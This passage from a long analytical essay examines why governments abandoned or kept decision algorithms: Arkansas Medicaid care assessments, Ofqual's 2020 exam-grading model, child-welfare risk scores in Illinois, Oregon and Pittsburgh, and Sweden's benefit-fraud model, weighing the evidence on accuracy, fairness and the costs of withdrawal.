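From then on, its claim was largely correct for new applicants and annual reassessments. The claim that all services would end was wrong, because the programme kept serving existing recipients. The department was also largely responsible for having no fallback. Griffen had told it in February 2017 that its notice was probably defective, and the supreme court agreed that November. When the department adopted the rule with public hearings, the ban ended less than five months after the injunction, even though the department had shelved the plan for a time after the contempt hearing. If it had started in November 2017, it could probably have had a valid rule before the injunction.

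The delay hurt people applying for care. By 31 August 2018, 1,869 new enrollees were waiting for care hours and 2,411 existing recipients were overdue for reassessment. White told legislators that several people had entered institutions while they waited. De Liban knew of two others who had entered institutions because of the algorithm's cuts. Luke Mattingly, who ran a care agency for older people, agreed that the cuts were wrong but objected to the freeze. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported his argument that even 30 hours would be a great help to someone who had none.

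Griffen's 2017 order protected only seven people, though it left nobody without care. The 2018 order covered the whole state, but new applicants could get no care while it was in force. A compromise could have barred further cuts to existing recipients and let the department use RUGs for new applicants until it had a valid rule. This would have met Mattingly's objection, but it is legally awkward because a rule that is invalid for lack of notice is invalid for new applicants too. A judge could more easily have delayed the injunction for a fixed period, but the cuts would have stayed in force during that time. Neither option would have restored the hours that other recipients had already lost. The injunction did not restore them either, because it did not set anyone's hours.

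### What replaced the algorithm

In September, two legislative health committees heard from recipients and recommended rejecting the new rule. A rules subcommittee approved it five days later, although its chairman said RUGs was not the system legislators wanted. The rule took effect on 1 October, and Griffen lifted his ban on 8 October. The department then went back to the algorithm until a new method replaced it in January 2019.

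Johnson and colleagues introduce their six-phase account of abandonment with this case and link the algorithm's end to the state court's ruling. But the ruling led directly only to a suspension. Before Griffen issued the injunction, officials had already said they would move to a new system and software provider, so the department might have abandoned RUGs anyway.

The new method, which was simpler but still algorithmic, classified 30 per cent of the people in the programme as ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by lawyers who challenged it. Many lost their care before they could appeal. The lawyers had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. They sued individual officials because people on Medicaid generally cannot recover money from a state for benefits it wrongly withheld. The state settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to fix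 the appeals process.

InterRAI's tools are still used elsewhere. According to KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026), nearly 900 Nebraskans with developmental disabilities had their care funding cut after their state adopted one, and Ohio and Indiana are introducing the same tool.

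## England's exam grades, 2020

In August 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to grade teenagers whose exams the government had cancelled because of Covid-19. It abandoned the model four days after the first results came out, whereas the Australian government took more than four years to stop using income averaging. The quick withdrawal had a drawback, because the teachers' predictions that replaced the model raised grades more than in any earlier year.

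Pupils in England usually take GCSE exams at 16, and many then take A levels at 18. Universities make offers that depend on A-level grades, which run from A* to E. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, cancelled the summer exams on 18 March. Ofqual had advised him that socially distanced exams would be the best option. He instead directed it to have grades calculated and to keep their national spread close to that of earlier years.

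### How the model set a grade

For each subject, schools submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have achieved, and ranked their pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual expected the predicted grades to be generous, so for most classes the model used only the ranking. The predictions were generous, and almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day.

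Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the calculation. For each A-level grade, the model started with *c*, the share of the school's pupils who had reached that grade or better in the subject over the previous three years. It then adjusted *c* for the ability of this year's group, using their GCSE results. National data showed how often pupils with given GCSE results went on to reach each A-level grade. Applied to this year's pupils, those data gave an expected share, *q*, and applied to the school's earlier pupils they gave another, *p*. The school's predicted share was

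*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

where *r* is the proportion of pupils with GCSE results on file, either this year or in the earlier years, whichever is lower. Exam boards then gave out the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

Suppose a school enters 20 pupils for an A level. Sixty pupils took the subject there in the previous three years, and none got an A, though six got a B. All 60 had GCSE results slightly below the national median. In Ofqual's illustrative table, 3.8 per cent of pupils at that level get an A or better. This year, 19 of the 20 pupils have similar GCSE results. The other, Amina, has GCSE results in the second-highest tenth, where 44.8 per cent get an A or better. Her teachers rank her first and predict an A.

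Here *p* is 3.8 per cent and *q* is (19 × 3.8 + 44.8) ÷ 20, or 5.85 per cent. If everyone's GCSE results are on file, *P* is 0 + 5.85 − 3.8 = 2.05 per cent. That is 0.41 of a pupil in a class of 20, which rounds to zero, so the school gets no As. The same sum for a B or better gives 13.05 per cent, or three pupils, and Amina gets a B along with the two pupils ranked below her. At a school where a fifth of earlier pupils had got As, the same girl with the same ranking would have got an A. (A last step moved some pupils near a boundary up or down to bring national totals into line, so a real Amina might have been lucky.)

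Ofqual made an exception for small classes, which had too few past results to predict grades. It measured a class's size as the harmonic mean (an average that falls closer to the smaller number) of its 2020 entry and its total entry in the earlier years. Below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. Above 15, the model alone determined grades, and in between, Ofqual blended the two. For example, a class of 8 with a total of 24 pupils over the previous three years had a size of 12, so the teachers' grades carried 30 per cent of the weight.

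This helped private schools, which have many small classes. Between 2019 and 2020, the share of A-level grades at A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges.

### What Ofqual knew before results day

Ofqual had tested 11 versions of the model by predicting the grades that pupils got in 2019. The version it chose gave the exact grade for 68 per cent of pupils in A-level history, 61 per cent in mathematics and 53 per cent in Latin. Robert Halfon, who chaired Parliament's Education Committee, later put the average at around 60 per cent. Ofqual emphasised that in 51 of 55 A levels, leaving out the smallest classes, more than 90 per cent of predictions were within one grade, but an error of one grade can lose someone a university place.

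The tests also assumed that teachers would rank their pupils perfectly. No teachers' rankings existed for 2019, so Ofqual used the order of the pupils' actual exam marks. It argued that the model was about as accurate as ordinary marking, in which examiners often give a different grade than a senior examiner would. That comparison is reasonable, but Ofqual acknowledged that it held only if the schools' rankings were correct. Ofqual had the real rankings from June, and *Cancellation of 2020 exams and 2021 exams series* (Halfon, 2020) criticised it for not using them for a meaningful trial run.

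The equality analysis was more reassuring. Ofqual checked whether the model's errors varied with the proportion of girls, poorer pupils or ethnic minorities at a school, and found only small effects. Gaps between groups in the 2020 A-level grades had also changed about as much as they do in a normal year. The day after results, the Department for Education confirmed that the model had cut the share of grades at C or above by 10.42 percentage points for pupils from poorer backgrounds and by 8.34 points for those from better-off ones. This seemed to contradict Ofqual's analysis, but the findings can both be true, because teachers may have been more generous to poorer pupils to begin with. Neither finding could show whether a strong pupil at a weak school had got a fair grade.

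Ofqual knew about pupils like Amina. In a statement to MPs, Ofqual (2020) estimated that the problem affected about 0.2 per cent of grades, and said it had relied on appeals because it could not tell in advance which grades to change. Yet its chair, Roger Taylor, described a usable warning sign in his evidence to the Education Committee, published as *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). If a school's predictions were mostly modest but one pupil's were far higher than the rest, that pupil was probably a real exception. Ofqual was working on a plan for exam boards to contact such pupils on results day. One MP wanted to know why Ofqual had not simply asked schools to identify them.

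In July, Jon Coles, a former director general at the education department, had warned ministers that the approach risked getting hundreds of thousands of results wrong. His warning was consistent with Ofqual's own tests, since 60 per cent accuracy would mean that about 287,000 of the 718,276 A-level grades were wrong. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help in April, but it and Ofqual could not agree on confidentiality terms. In July the Education Committee urged Ofqual to publish the model at once, but Ofqual waited until results day. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the official statistics watchdog, supported the delay on the grounds that early publication could influence teachers' grades or lead to confusing estimates.

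The last warning came from Scotland, which withdrew its own standardised grades days before England's results. Taylor told MPs that the Scottish objection was about disadvantaged communities, and that Ofqual was confident its model did not penalise them.

### Four days in August

Williamson responded to Scotland's reversal by announcing that pupils could now appeal to receive the grade they had got in a mock exam, a practice paper that schools set in their own ways. Ofqual advised him that it could not be confident of delivering valid grades this way. Its board had no chance to consider the policy before he announced it.

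A-level results came out on Thursday 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1 per cent of teachers' grades, left 58.7 per cent unchanged and raised 2.2 per cent. Students protested in London over the following days.

At about three o'clock on Saturday afternoon, Ofqual published criteria for a valid mock result, which it had cleared with the department. That evening Williamson phoned Sally Collier, the chief regulator, to say that the criteria did not match government policy. She refused to take them down, and he then phoned Taylor with the same objection. The board met at around ten, and the criteria came down at about eleven, according to Halfon.

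By then Taylor thought the situation was "rapidly getting out of control". He expected that appeals based on mock exams would in effect give 85 or 90 per cent of candidates their teachers' grade, while a few with no suitable mock would miss out. The appeals would also take time that university applicants did not have. On Sunday evening the board chose to use teachers' grades for everyone, and Taylor announced the change on Monday 17 August. The change also applied to GCSEs, whose results were due that Thursday.

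A whole year group received its grades on the same morning and could compare them with what teachers expected. This was the change during those four days. Nobody had discovered a new fault in the model, and Ofqual maintained that it had worked exactly as intended. Unlike the pupils, Robodebt's recipients got their letters separately, and many had no way of knowing that others had the same problem. Ofqual also had a fallback that Arkansas lacked, because schools had already submitted a predicted grade for every pupil and exam boards did not have to assess anyone again.

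### Who made the decision

Taylor told MPs that Williamson had cancelled the exams and ordered calculated grades, that Ofqual had designed the model, and that Ofqual's board had decided to drop it. The department's statement of 19 August also implied that Ofqual had made the final decision and the department had agreed.

Politicians disagreed about who or what was to blame. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm", while The Independent reported that Kate Green, Labour's education spokeswoman, held Williamson responsible. BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support* reported that Collier resigned.

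Ofqual probably did take the last step, but Williamson had left it little choice by announcing an appeal route that it could not run properly. Ofqual had more freedom earlier. The law requires it to "have regard to" government policy, and Taylor said it could refuse a direction that contradicted its statutory duties, one of which is to maintain public confidence. Ofqual accepted that it could have rejected the original direction, but had judged that going ahead was best for students.

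Ofqual also gave no public warning. Collier appeared before the Education Committee on 10 June (Sherwood 2020, *The exams catastrophe*) and did not mention the doubts that Ofqual's board minutes later revealed. Halfon argued that the board should have had a plan for responding to a direction that was unlikely to command confidence. With such a plan, it might have settled on a fallback in June, when universities still had time to prepare.

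### What the teachers' grades cost

The figures below show the share of A-level entries in England at each grade or better.

| Grade or better | 2019 exams | 2020 model | 2020 teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| A | 25.2% | 27.6% | 37.7% |
| B | 51.1% | 53.8% | 64.9% |
| C | 75.5% | 78.0% | 87.0% |

The final results were slightly higher than the teachers' grades because pupils kept the model's grade if it was better, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). At 2019 rates, about 90,000 fewer entries would have received an A or A*.

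Universities had begun to fill places using Thursday's grades. By Monday, some applicants they had rejected had met their offers, but other students might already have taken those places. Although the government lifted a temporary cap on student numbers, universities still asked some applicants to oversubscribed courses to wait a year. This also hurt the next year's applicants, who had to compete with students holding the higher 2020 grades.

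The switch was also unfair to pupils whose schools had been strict. Schools that checked their predictions against past results had submitted lower grades than schools that gave everyone the benefit of the doubt, and nothing now corrected for the difference. Thousands of students taking BTECs, which are vocational qualifications, had to wait longer for their results because officials didn't consider BTECs until the last minute. Ofqual knew the model's error rates, but it didn't know how accurate the teachers' grades were because it had no comparable data from earlier years to test them against.

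### Fair on average

Taylor defended the model with the example of 1,000 pupils who each have an 80 per cent chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them miss it in the exam. Without exams, all 1,000 can reasonably think of themselves as A-grade students, but giving them all an A inflates the results. If the national total of As must stay the same, someone has to choose 200 pupils who won't get one, and no algorithm can avoid that. Taylor concluded that the "fundamental mistake" had been to think people would ever accept grades awarded this way.

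He was right that much of the unfairness came from the target Williamson had set. The principle of adjusting teachers' grades also had wide support beforehand, including from the teaching unions. Even with the small-class exception, the model reduced the advantage private schools would have had under teachers' grades alone.

Although the model was a defensible way to keep standards level between schools, its grades were a poor reason to refuse a particular student a university place. A pupil who misses an A in an exam has at least had the chance to earn it. Amina lost her A because of how other pupils had done at her school, and nothing she did after her teachers ranked her could change that. The model's errors also fell predictably on pupils who were much stronger than their school's recent record. Autumn exams were supposed to give disappointed students another chance, but for many they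 came too late to save a university place.

Ofqual could have reduced the worst of this without a better algorithm. If 0.2 per cent of A-level grades were anomalous, that is about 1,400 grades, and Ofqual had two months to ask schools about the most likely cases. But exam boards would still have lowered about 280,000 A-level grades, so the protests would probably have happened anyway.

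## Child-welfare risk scores in Illinois, Oregon and Pittsburgh

Child-welfare agencies in the United States receive more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate, so call screeners decide, sometimes in minutes, which families to visit. Some agencies give screeners a risk score to help them decide. Illinois stopped using one in 2017 and Oregon in June 2022, but Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has kept the score it introduced in 2016.

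A screener who orders a needless investigation can set off a case that ends with a court taking a child from capable parents, and one who wrongly dismisses a report can leave a child with someone who injures them. The agency should withdraw a score that makes these mistakes more common. Withdrawing a score that makes them rarer does harm, though nobody can tell afterwards which children were hurt.

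### How a screening score works

When a report comes in, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool looks up the children, their parents, other people in the household and the alleged abusers in records the county already holds. It draws on earlier child-welfare reports, court and jail records, contact with other county services, and birth records. A statistical model, which does not use race as an input, combines these to predict whether a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*).

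Each child gets a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest in the household. The predicted risk of removal from home rises steeply near the top of the scale. For a similar tool in Colorado, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, put it at under 0.5 per cent for a score of 1, 14 per cent for 15 and 48 per cent for 20. Even at the highest score, slightly more than half the children would probably stay at home.

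Suppose a teacher reports that a seven-year-old often comes to school hungry. The screener reads the allegation and the family's history, then runs the tool. If the highest score is above 17, the screen shows a high-risk notice instead of a number. The county then investigates by default, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the report. A family with a score below 11 and no child under 12 gets a low-risk notice, which recommends against investigating. Otherwise, the screener sees the number and decides. The score matters for reports that mainly allege neglect, which are much more common than reports of abuse as state law defines it. The county must investigate all of those abuse reports, whatever the score.

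Removals are easy to count, but they are decisions by the authorities, so the model learns which children the authorities removed in the past, rightly or wrongly. Sarah Morris, a Denver lawyer who works with an office that represents parents, told the ABA Journal in *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* that such a tool is "processing its own process". The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", but the model predicts removal, which is not quite the same.

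Removal and harm do overlap. The tool's developers and several colleagues compared scores with hospital records, as reported in Contemporary Pediatrics' *Using maltreatment to predict hospitalization for injury rate*. High-risk children had 2.0 abuse-related injuries per 1,000, against 0.2 per 1,000 for low-risk children. The scores had no link with cancer, which is reassuring because a measure of maltreatment shouldn't predict it. But these injuries were rare even among high-risk children, so a high score is weak evidence that anyone is injuring a particular child.

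### Why Illinois and Oregon stopped

The Illinois tool estimated a child's chance of death or serious injury. The state's child-welfare department stopped using it after it produced implausibly high risk scores and failed to flag children who then died. The missed deaths are weaker evidence against the tool than they seem, because few reported children die and even a useful tool will miss some of those who do.

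The implausible scores are more damaging, and an agency can check for them without a trial. If a tool gives 1,000 children a 90 per cent chance of serious injury within two years, about 900 of them should be injured. If only 20 are, the estimates are badly wrong, because investigators could hardly have prevented the other 880 injuries. The tool might still rank children in roughly the right order, but screeners who see that many very high scores will either investigate everyone or learn to ignore the scores. In Illinois, the missed deaths gave officials reason to doubt the ranking too.

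Allegheny's tool inspired the Oregon human services department's own, the Safety at Screening Tool. According to *Child-Welfare Agency Drops AI*, a newsletter summary of Associated Press reporting, the developers trained two models on hundreds of thousands of past reports. One used reports that had led to an investigation and predicted removal within two years. The other used reports that had not led to an investigation and predicted a future one. The developers accepted that some bias was inevitable and hoped to reduce it by modelling the two outcomes separately and using a finer scale, from 0 to 100.

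In April 2022 the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation of Allegheny's tool. About a month later, it became public that Oregon would stop using its own tool at the end of June. An official told the AP that a change in the screening process had made the tool unnecessary. But two AP reporters, Ho and Burke (2023), wrote in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare* that Oregon had dropped the tool over racial equity concerns. Both accounts could be true, since a department might redesign its screening to reduce disparities. Either way, the public criticism just before the decision was of Allegheny's tool.

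### The objections to Allegheny's tool

The Associated Press investigation raised concerns about secrecy and racial bias. Families and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the scores, according to the Pulitzer Center's version of the story. A parent therefore can't find out whether a mistaken record raised the score, or whether the score influenced the decision to investigate.

The evidence on race came from Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, a team centred on Carnegie Mellon University. They compared the decisions Allegheny's workers had made using the tool with the decisions the county would have made by following the score alone, and found that the score alone would have produced a larger gap between Black and white children. County officials objected that the data were old and that the researchers had prepared them differently, and sent an updated set on 27 April 2022. Two days later, Stapleton,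 Cheng and colleagues (2022) reported in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* that the main findings still held.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) examines a period when a technical fault showed wrong scores to screeners in Allegheny County. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nothing on the screen marked it as an error. This suggests that screeners use their own judgement, and it is a good argument against letting the score decide by itself.

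The tool's use of disability data has also drawn criticism. Ho and Burke reported that the tool had at times used data on disability benefits and on diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders. HRDAG (2023), a human rights research group that examined the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union, described a concern that the tool was "forever flagging" disabled parents. Traci LaLiberte, a researcher on child welfare and disability, objected that such data measure what people can't change about themselves rather than how they behave. The county replied that the data help to predict whether a child will be removed from home, and that it had sometimes taken disability-related items out of the tool. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the developers, told the ABA Journal that she knew of no risk assessment, on paper or by computer, that ignores parents' mental health.

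The county's reply is probably true, but it doesn't answer the objection. A diagnosis could predict removal because the illness makes it harder to care for a child, or because agencies are quicker to take children from parents with a diagnosis. The model would be equally accurate either way.

### The Justice Department and the tool's status in 2026

In January 2023 Ho and Burke reported that civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department were examining the tool and had urged people to file formal complaints. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh family lawyer, had filed one for Andrew and Lauren Hackney. The county had taken their baby daughter in November 2021, after a hospital treated her for dehydration. Frank told the ABA Journal that the department, which declined to comment, opened an official investigation in February 2023. She also said that a caseworker had told the couple, "The machine has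 labeled you as high-risk." If so, the caseworker knew about a score that the county's rules barred them from seeing.

Almost four years on, the department appears to have published no outcome. NCCPR (2026), a group that campaigns against needless removals, doubted in April that the investigation was continuing. The Hackneys sued the county and several of its staff for disability discrimination in February 2024, according to WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter*, which also reported that the foster parents had adopted the girl. A federal judge has refused to dismiss the suit, and it is still going on. It is mainly about what caseworkers told the court and demanded of the parents, and the nurse who reported the couple had specifically raised their disabilities, so a verdict might reveal little about the score.

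Federal policy has moved in the tools' favour. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency that oversees child welfare, promoted predictive models in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026). In August, ACF (2026) announced $6 million for ten jurisdictions to pilot such models. At the end of October 2026, Allegheny's website still described its tool as in use.

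### The evidence that scores help

Soon after the tool's launch, Allegheny County hired two Stanford researchers to evaluate it. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared two groups of more than 30,000 children, one from before the launch and one from after. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. According to MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*, screeners became more accurate about white children, but not noticeably more consistent. This is a modest success, and the accuracy measure depends partly on the agency's own behaviour, because a screener's decision to investigate counts as accurate even if the investigator then opens a case without good reason.

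A separate ethical review for the county found the tool appropriate, largely because it was more accurate than the previous screening method. Until 2016, screeners could look up most of the same records, but they had little guidance on how to use them, and the county couldn't tell whether they had looked.

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared outcomes for Black and white children using 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, the county investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving white children. Afterwards the gap was about 7.6 points. In this simple comparison, nearly all of the narrowing came from a lower investigation rate for Black families, since the rate for white families hardly changed. The gap in removals within three months also shrank by about 1.7 points, roughly half. The researchers found fewer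 false positives and fewer missed cases in both groups, though they too judged errors by whether the child was later removed.

Something else might have narrowed the gaps over those years. To account for this in removals, the researchers used abuse reports as a comparison group, since the county had to investigate those whatever the score, and they got similar results. They couldn't do the same for screening decisions. Two of the three authors also built the tool, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the study, though not to dismiss it.

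Grimon and Mills ran the strongest study, a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The software randomly assigned each household to one of two groups the first time someone reported the family during the trial. For one group, the team of about five workers who discussed the report could see a score. For the other, the score stayed hidden, even if someone reported the family again. Workers wrote down the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see one. The researchers then matched the children to statewide hospital records.

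Children in the group without scores averaged 0.166 hospital admissions for injury. The average was 0.034 lower with scores, a difference of 21 per cent. (Grimon and Mills had put it at 29 per cent in a version from January 2025.) The *p*-value was 0.068, so a difference at least this large would appear about 7 times in 100 if the scores had no effect. An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower with scores, with a *p*-value of 0.046. The researchers had chosen the six kinds in advance, but not how to combine them. All six were less common with scores, although visits that doctors explicitly recorded as maltreatment were too rare to support any conclusion.

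When teams saw a score, they chose different families to investigate, but not more families overall or more of those with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, and on 6 per cent when it had not. Teams that saw scores also wrote more in their notes about siblings, custody and what was new since the last report. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the current allegation. They can't rule out that seeing any score, high or low, was a useful reminder to think about the past. In that case, a good checklist might provide some of the same benefit.

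### Why the studies seem to conflict

Cheng's team found that the score would have widened the racial gap, and Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool narrowed it. Both can be right. These invented figures show how:

| Who decides | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers without a score | 50% | 39% | 11 points |
| The score alone | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
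| Workers with the score | 46% | 38% | 8 points |

Cheng's team compared the second row with the third, and Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the first with the third. Workers who see a score can do better than the score alone or workers without one. For example, they can leave alone a low-scoring family they might otherwise have investigated, and overrule a high score that depends on old records. An official considering withdrawing the tool needs the comparison between the first and third rows, because workers would then decide without it.

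The county never meant the tool to run without people, but Rittenhouse and colleagues go a little too far in calling the comparison with the score alone "purely theoretical" for that reason. At the highest scores, the county investigates unless a supervisor agrees not to, and a supervisor with a long queue may seldom override that default. Cheng's result shows what would happen if staff stopped overriding the score.

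The studies also measure different outcomes. Rittenhouse and colleagues judged decisions by later removals, which may carry the same bias as the records the model was trained on. Hospital injuries are better evidence of harm because child-welfare staff don't diagnose them. But much neglect never leads to a hospital visit, and injury figures also leave out the effects of needless investigations on families.

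The Colorado trial can't settle the argument about Allegheny. Only 170 of its children were Black, so its finding that scores reduced the racial gap in investigations is tentative. Its tool had no high-risk default and used neither disability nor race. Neither that trial nor the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues measured what happens to disabled parents, who were the Justice Department's main concern. Removing every disability-related item from the Allegheny tool might meet much of that concern, and the county could measure how much accuracy it lost. However, other records, such as earlier reports to the agency, might contain some of the same information.

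### What a withdrawal could cost

If the Colorado estimate held elsewhere, an agency that withdrew its score would see about 340 more injury admissions per 10,000 children reported, over the following year or so. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 30 fewer admissions to about 710 more. An official who ignores the estimate because it narrowly misses conventional statistical significance is assuming that admissions would not rise, even though the most likely increase is about 340.

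Nobody would attribute most of those injuries to the withdrawal, because each would look like one that might have happened anyway. The Hackneys, by contrast, can name the tool they believe flagged them. A child's death does make news, as it did in Illinois, but people can blame a tool for failing to predict it only if the agency has one. An official who wants to avoid criticism therefore has a reason to withdraw a score even when it helps.

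The effect of withdrawing a score also depends on what replaces it. About two thirds of states use some version of Structured Decision Making, in which workers assess risk by hand, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). ACF, which was promoting the algorithmic alternative at the time, said that manual tools are slow, open to human error and barely predictive. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon welcomed his state's decision, saying that children's safety "cannot be left to untested algorithms". An untested questionnaire is not obviously safer, so an agency that drops a score for lack of evidence should also require evidence for whatever replaces it.

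Illinois had evidence about its own tool, but Oregon's stated reasons for dropping its tool don't show that it did harm. A new screening process is a practical reason to drop a tool that no longer fits it. Racial equity is a serious reason, but the best evidence for it at the time came from Allegheny and concerned the score alone, without the workers' judgment. Oregon's tool had a different design, and neither account of the decision mentions a comparison of what Oregon's screeners did with and without it.

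The department may still have been right to stop using the tool. It had no trial showing that the tool helped, and an agency that uses secret scores on families ought to be able to show that they do some good. But it could have gathered some evidence of how the tool affected Oregon's families by withholding the score from a random half of reports during the last few months of use, as the Colorado county was doing until that March.

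## Sweden's benefit-fraud model, 2013 to 2025

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used a machine-learning model to choose which parents to investigate for benefit fraud. An inspectorate concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat applicants equally, but the agency rejected the finding. In November 2024, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reached a similar conclusion from the same data (Lighthouse Reports, 2024). The agency stopped using the model in summer 2025, weeks after the data protection authority asked about it. No authority has ruled on whether the model was lawful.

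### What the model did

Temporary parental benefit pays parents who miss work to look after a sick child. Försäkringskassan handles about five million claims a year, mostly by software, according to its 2026 request to the government for a change in the law, *Framställning om ändringar i lagen (2024:1300) om uppgiftsskyldighet i fråga om frånvaro*. Most overpayments go to parents who claim for time when they were at work.

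The agency had used machine learning to pick out claims for a closer look since at least 2013, according to Amnesty International. The model gave each applicant a risk score, and a high enough score automatically started an investigation. Ordinary caseworkers handled some of these cases and allowed for honest mistakes. The cases with the highest scores went to a separate control department, which investigates suspected intentional fraud. The agency has refused to disclose which facts about a parent the model used.

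Suppose a nurse stays home for three days with a feverish child and claims benefit for those days. Normally the software approves the claim and she gets the money at about the time her employer docks her pay. If the model gives her a high score, her payment may wait until someone investigates, and nobody tells her that an algorithm selected her claim.

### The inspectorate's finding

The inspectorate for social insurance (ISF) supervises the agency and is independent of it. Its 2018 report used the results of investigations from 2017. The model had selected most of the people investigated, but the agency had picked some at random. ISF compared each demographic group's share of the mistakes in the random sample with its share of the mistakes the model found. For example, if women made 55 per cent of the mistakes in the random sample but 70 per cent of those the model found, the model was selecting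 women more than their share of mistakes justified. According to Lighthouse Reports, ISF concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment".

The agency replied that it was not clear whether these were "accepted ways of testing equal treatment". It had a point, because researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness and some conflict. But the agency could have named a better test and published the results. Instead, it designed its own test and has kept the results secret.

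Others besides ISF also raised concerns. In 2016 a Swedish committee on privacy called the practice "citizen profiling" and warned of extreme risks to personal integrity. In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal.

### How the journalists got the data

Lighthouse Reports first asked the agency about its algorithms in October 2021. Over three years, Lighthouse sent dozens of freedom-of-information requests and went to court twice, and the agency refused nearly everything. When the reporters, as a test, asked for figures that the agency had already printed in its annual reports, it told them the figures were confidential.

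They then asked ISF for the data behind its 2018 report, and ISF handed over the dataset that the agency had withheld. It covered 6,129 people, of whom the model had chosen 5,082 and the agency had picked 1,047 at random. For each person it recorded whether investigators had found a mistake, but not whether the mistake was deliberate.

### Why the random sample matters

An agency that looks only at the claims its model flags can miss unequal treatment completely. In these invented figures, a model scores 10,000 claims from women and 10,000 from men:

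| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims | 600 | 300 |
| Flagged claims with a mistake | 300 | 150 |
| Flagged claims without a mistake | 300 | 150 |
| All claims with a mistake | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of correct claims wrongly flagged | 3.3% | 1.7% |

The agency learns the figures in the first three rows from its own investigations. Half the flags are correct for each sex, so the model appears equally reliable for women and men. The agency also finds twice as many mistakes among women, which makes the extra scrutiny of them seem justified.

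But women and men make the same number of mistakes. The model finds 30 per cent of the women's mistakes and only 15 per cent of the men's, and a woman whose claim is correct is twice as likely to be investigated as a man whose claim is correct. The agency can't work out the fourth row from the flagged claims, because nobody has checked the other 19,100. It can estimate that row if it also checks 1,000 claims drawn at random and finds mistakes in about 10 per cent of both women's and men's claims.

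### What the 2017 data showed

Lighthouse Reports tested the real model against six definitions of fairness. The table gives three of the results, each as a ratio between the first group and the second.

| Groups compared | Chance of selection | Chance of selection if the claim was correct | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | about 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
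| Without and with a degree | 3.31 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

(A person has a foreign background if they, or both their parents, were born abroad.)

The evidence is clearest for women. They made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, yet the model selected them more often and was right about them slightly less often. The sample included only about 590 women and 460 men. If a fifth of claims contained mistakes, as the agency's random checks found for years, a real difference of four or five percentage points could go undetected in a sample this small. But even a difference of that size, such as 22 per cent of women against 17 per cent of men, would be smaller than the gap in selection.

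The agency had a better argument about the other three groups. The model's flags on them were right more often than its flags on their comparison groups, so an official who cared only about finding mistakes might have wanted to flag even more people in these groups. But each group made up a larger share of the model's flags than of the mistakes in the random sample. The model was also more likely to miss mistakes by people with Swedish backgrounds, degrees or higher incomes.

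Selection was rare in every group. Lighthouse Reports assumed that the model had scored all 977,730 people who applied in 2017, which makes the overall chance of selection about 1 in 190. ISF had supplied separate tables for each characteristic, so nobody could tell how far the results for women and for low earners described the same people. The data were seven years old by publication, and the pattern may have changed since, but the agency refused to release newer figures.

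### The agency's defence

The agency did not dispute the analysis. Anders Viseth, who oversaw the algorithm, argued that an investigation is not a disadvantage because a human makes the final decision. This is hard to accept, since investigations delayed payments and the reporters found parents left without money for essentials. The agency also had a procedure for making sure that its models selected people fairly, and when asked why it had created one, it replied that this was "appropriate". It would hardly need such a procedure if selection did no harm.

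The procedure was weak. It first compared each group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model flagged. A group passed unless its share doubled, halved or moved by more than 30 percentage points. Only a group that failed got a second test, which compared its share of the people flagged with its share of the mistakes found among them and allowed a difference of 10 percentage points. If the group failed again, the legal department decided whether the agency could use the model anyway.

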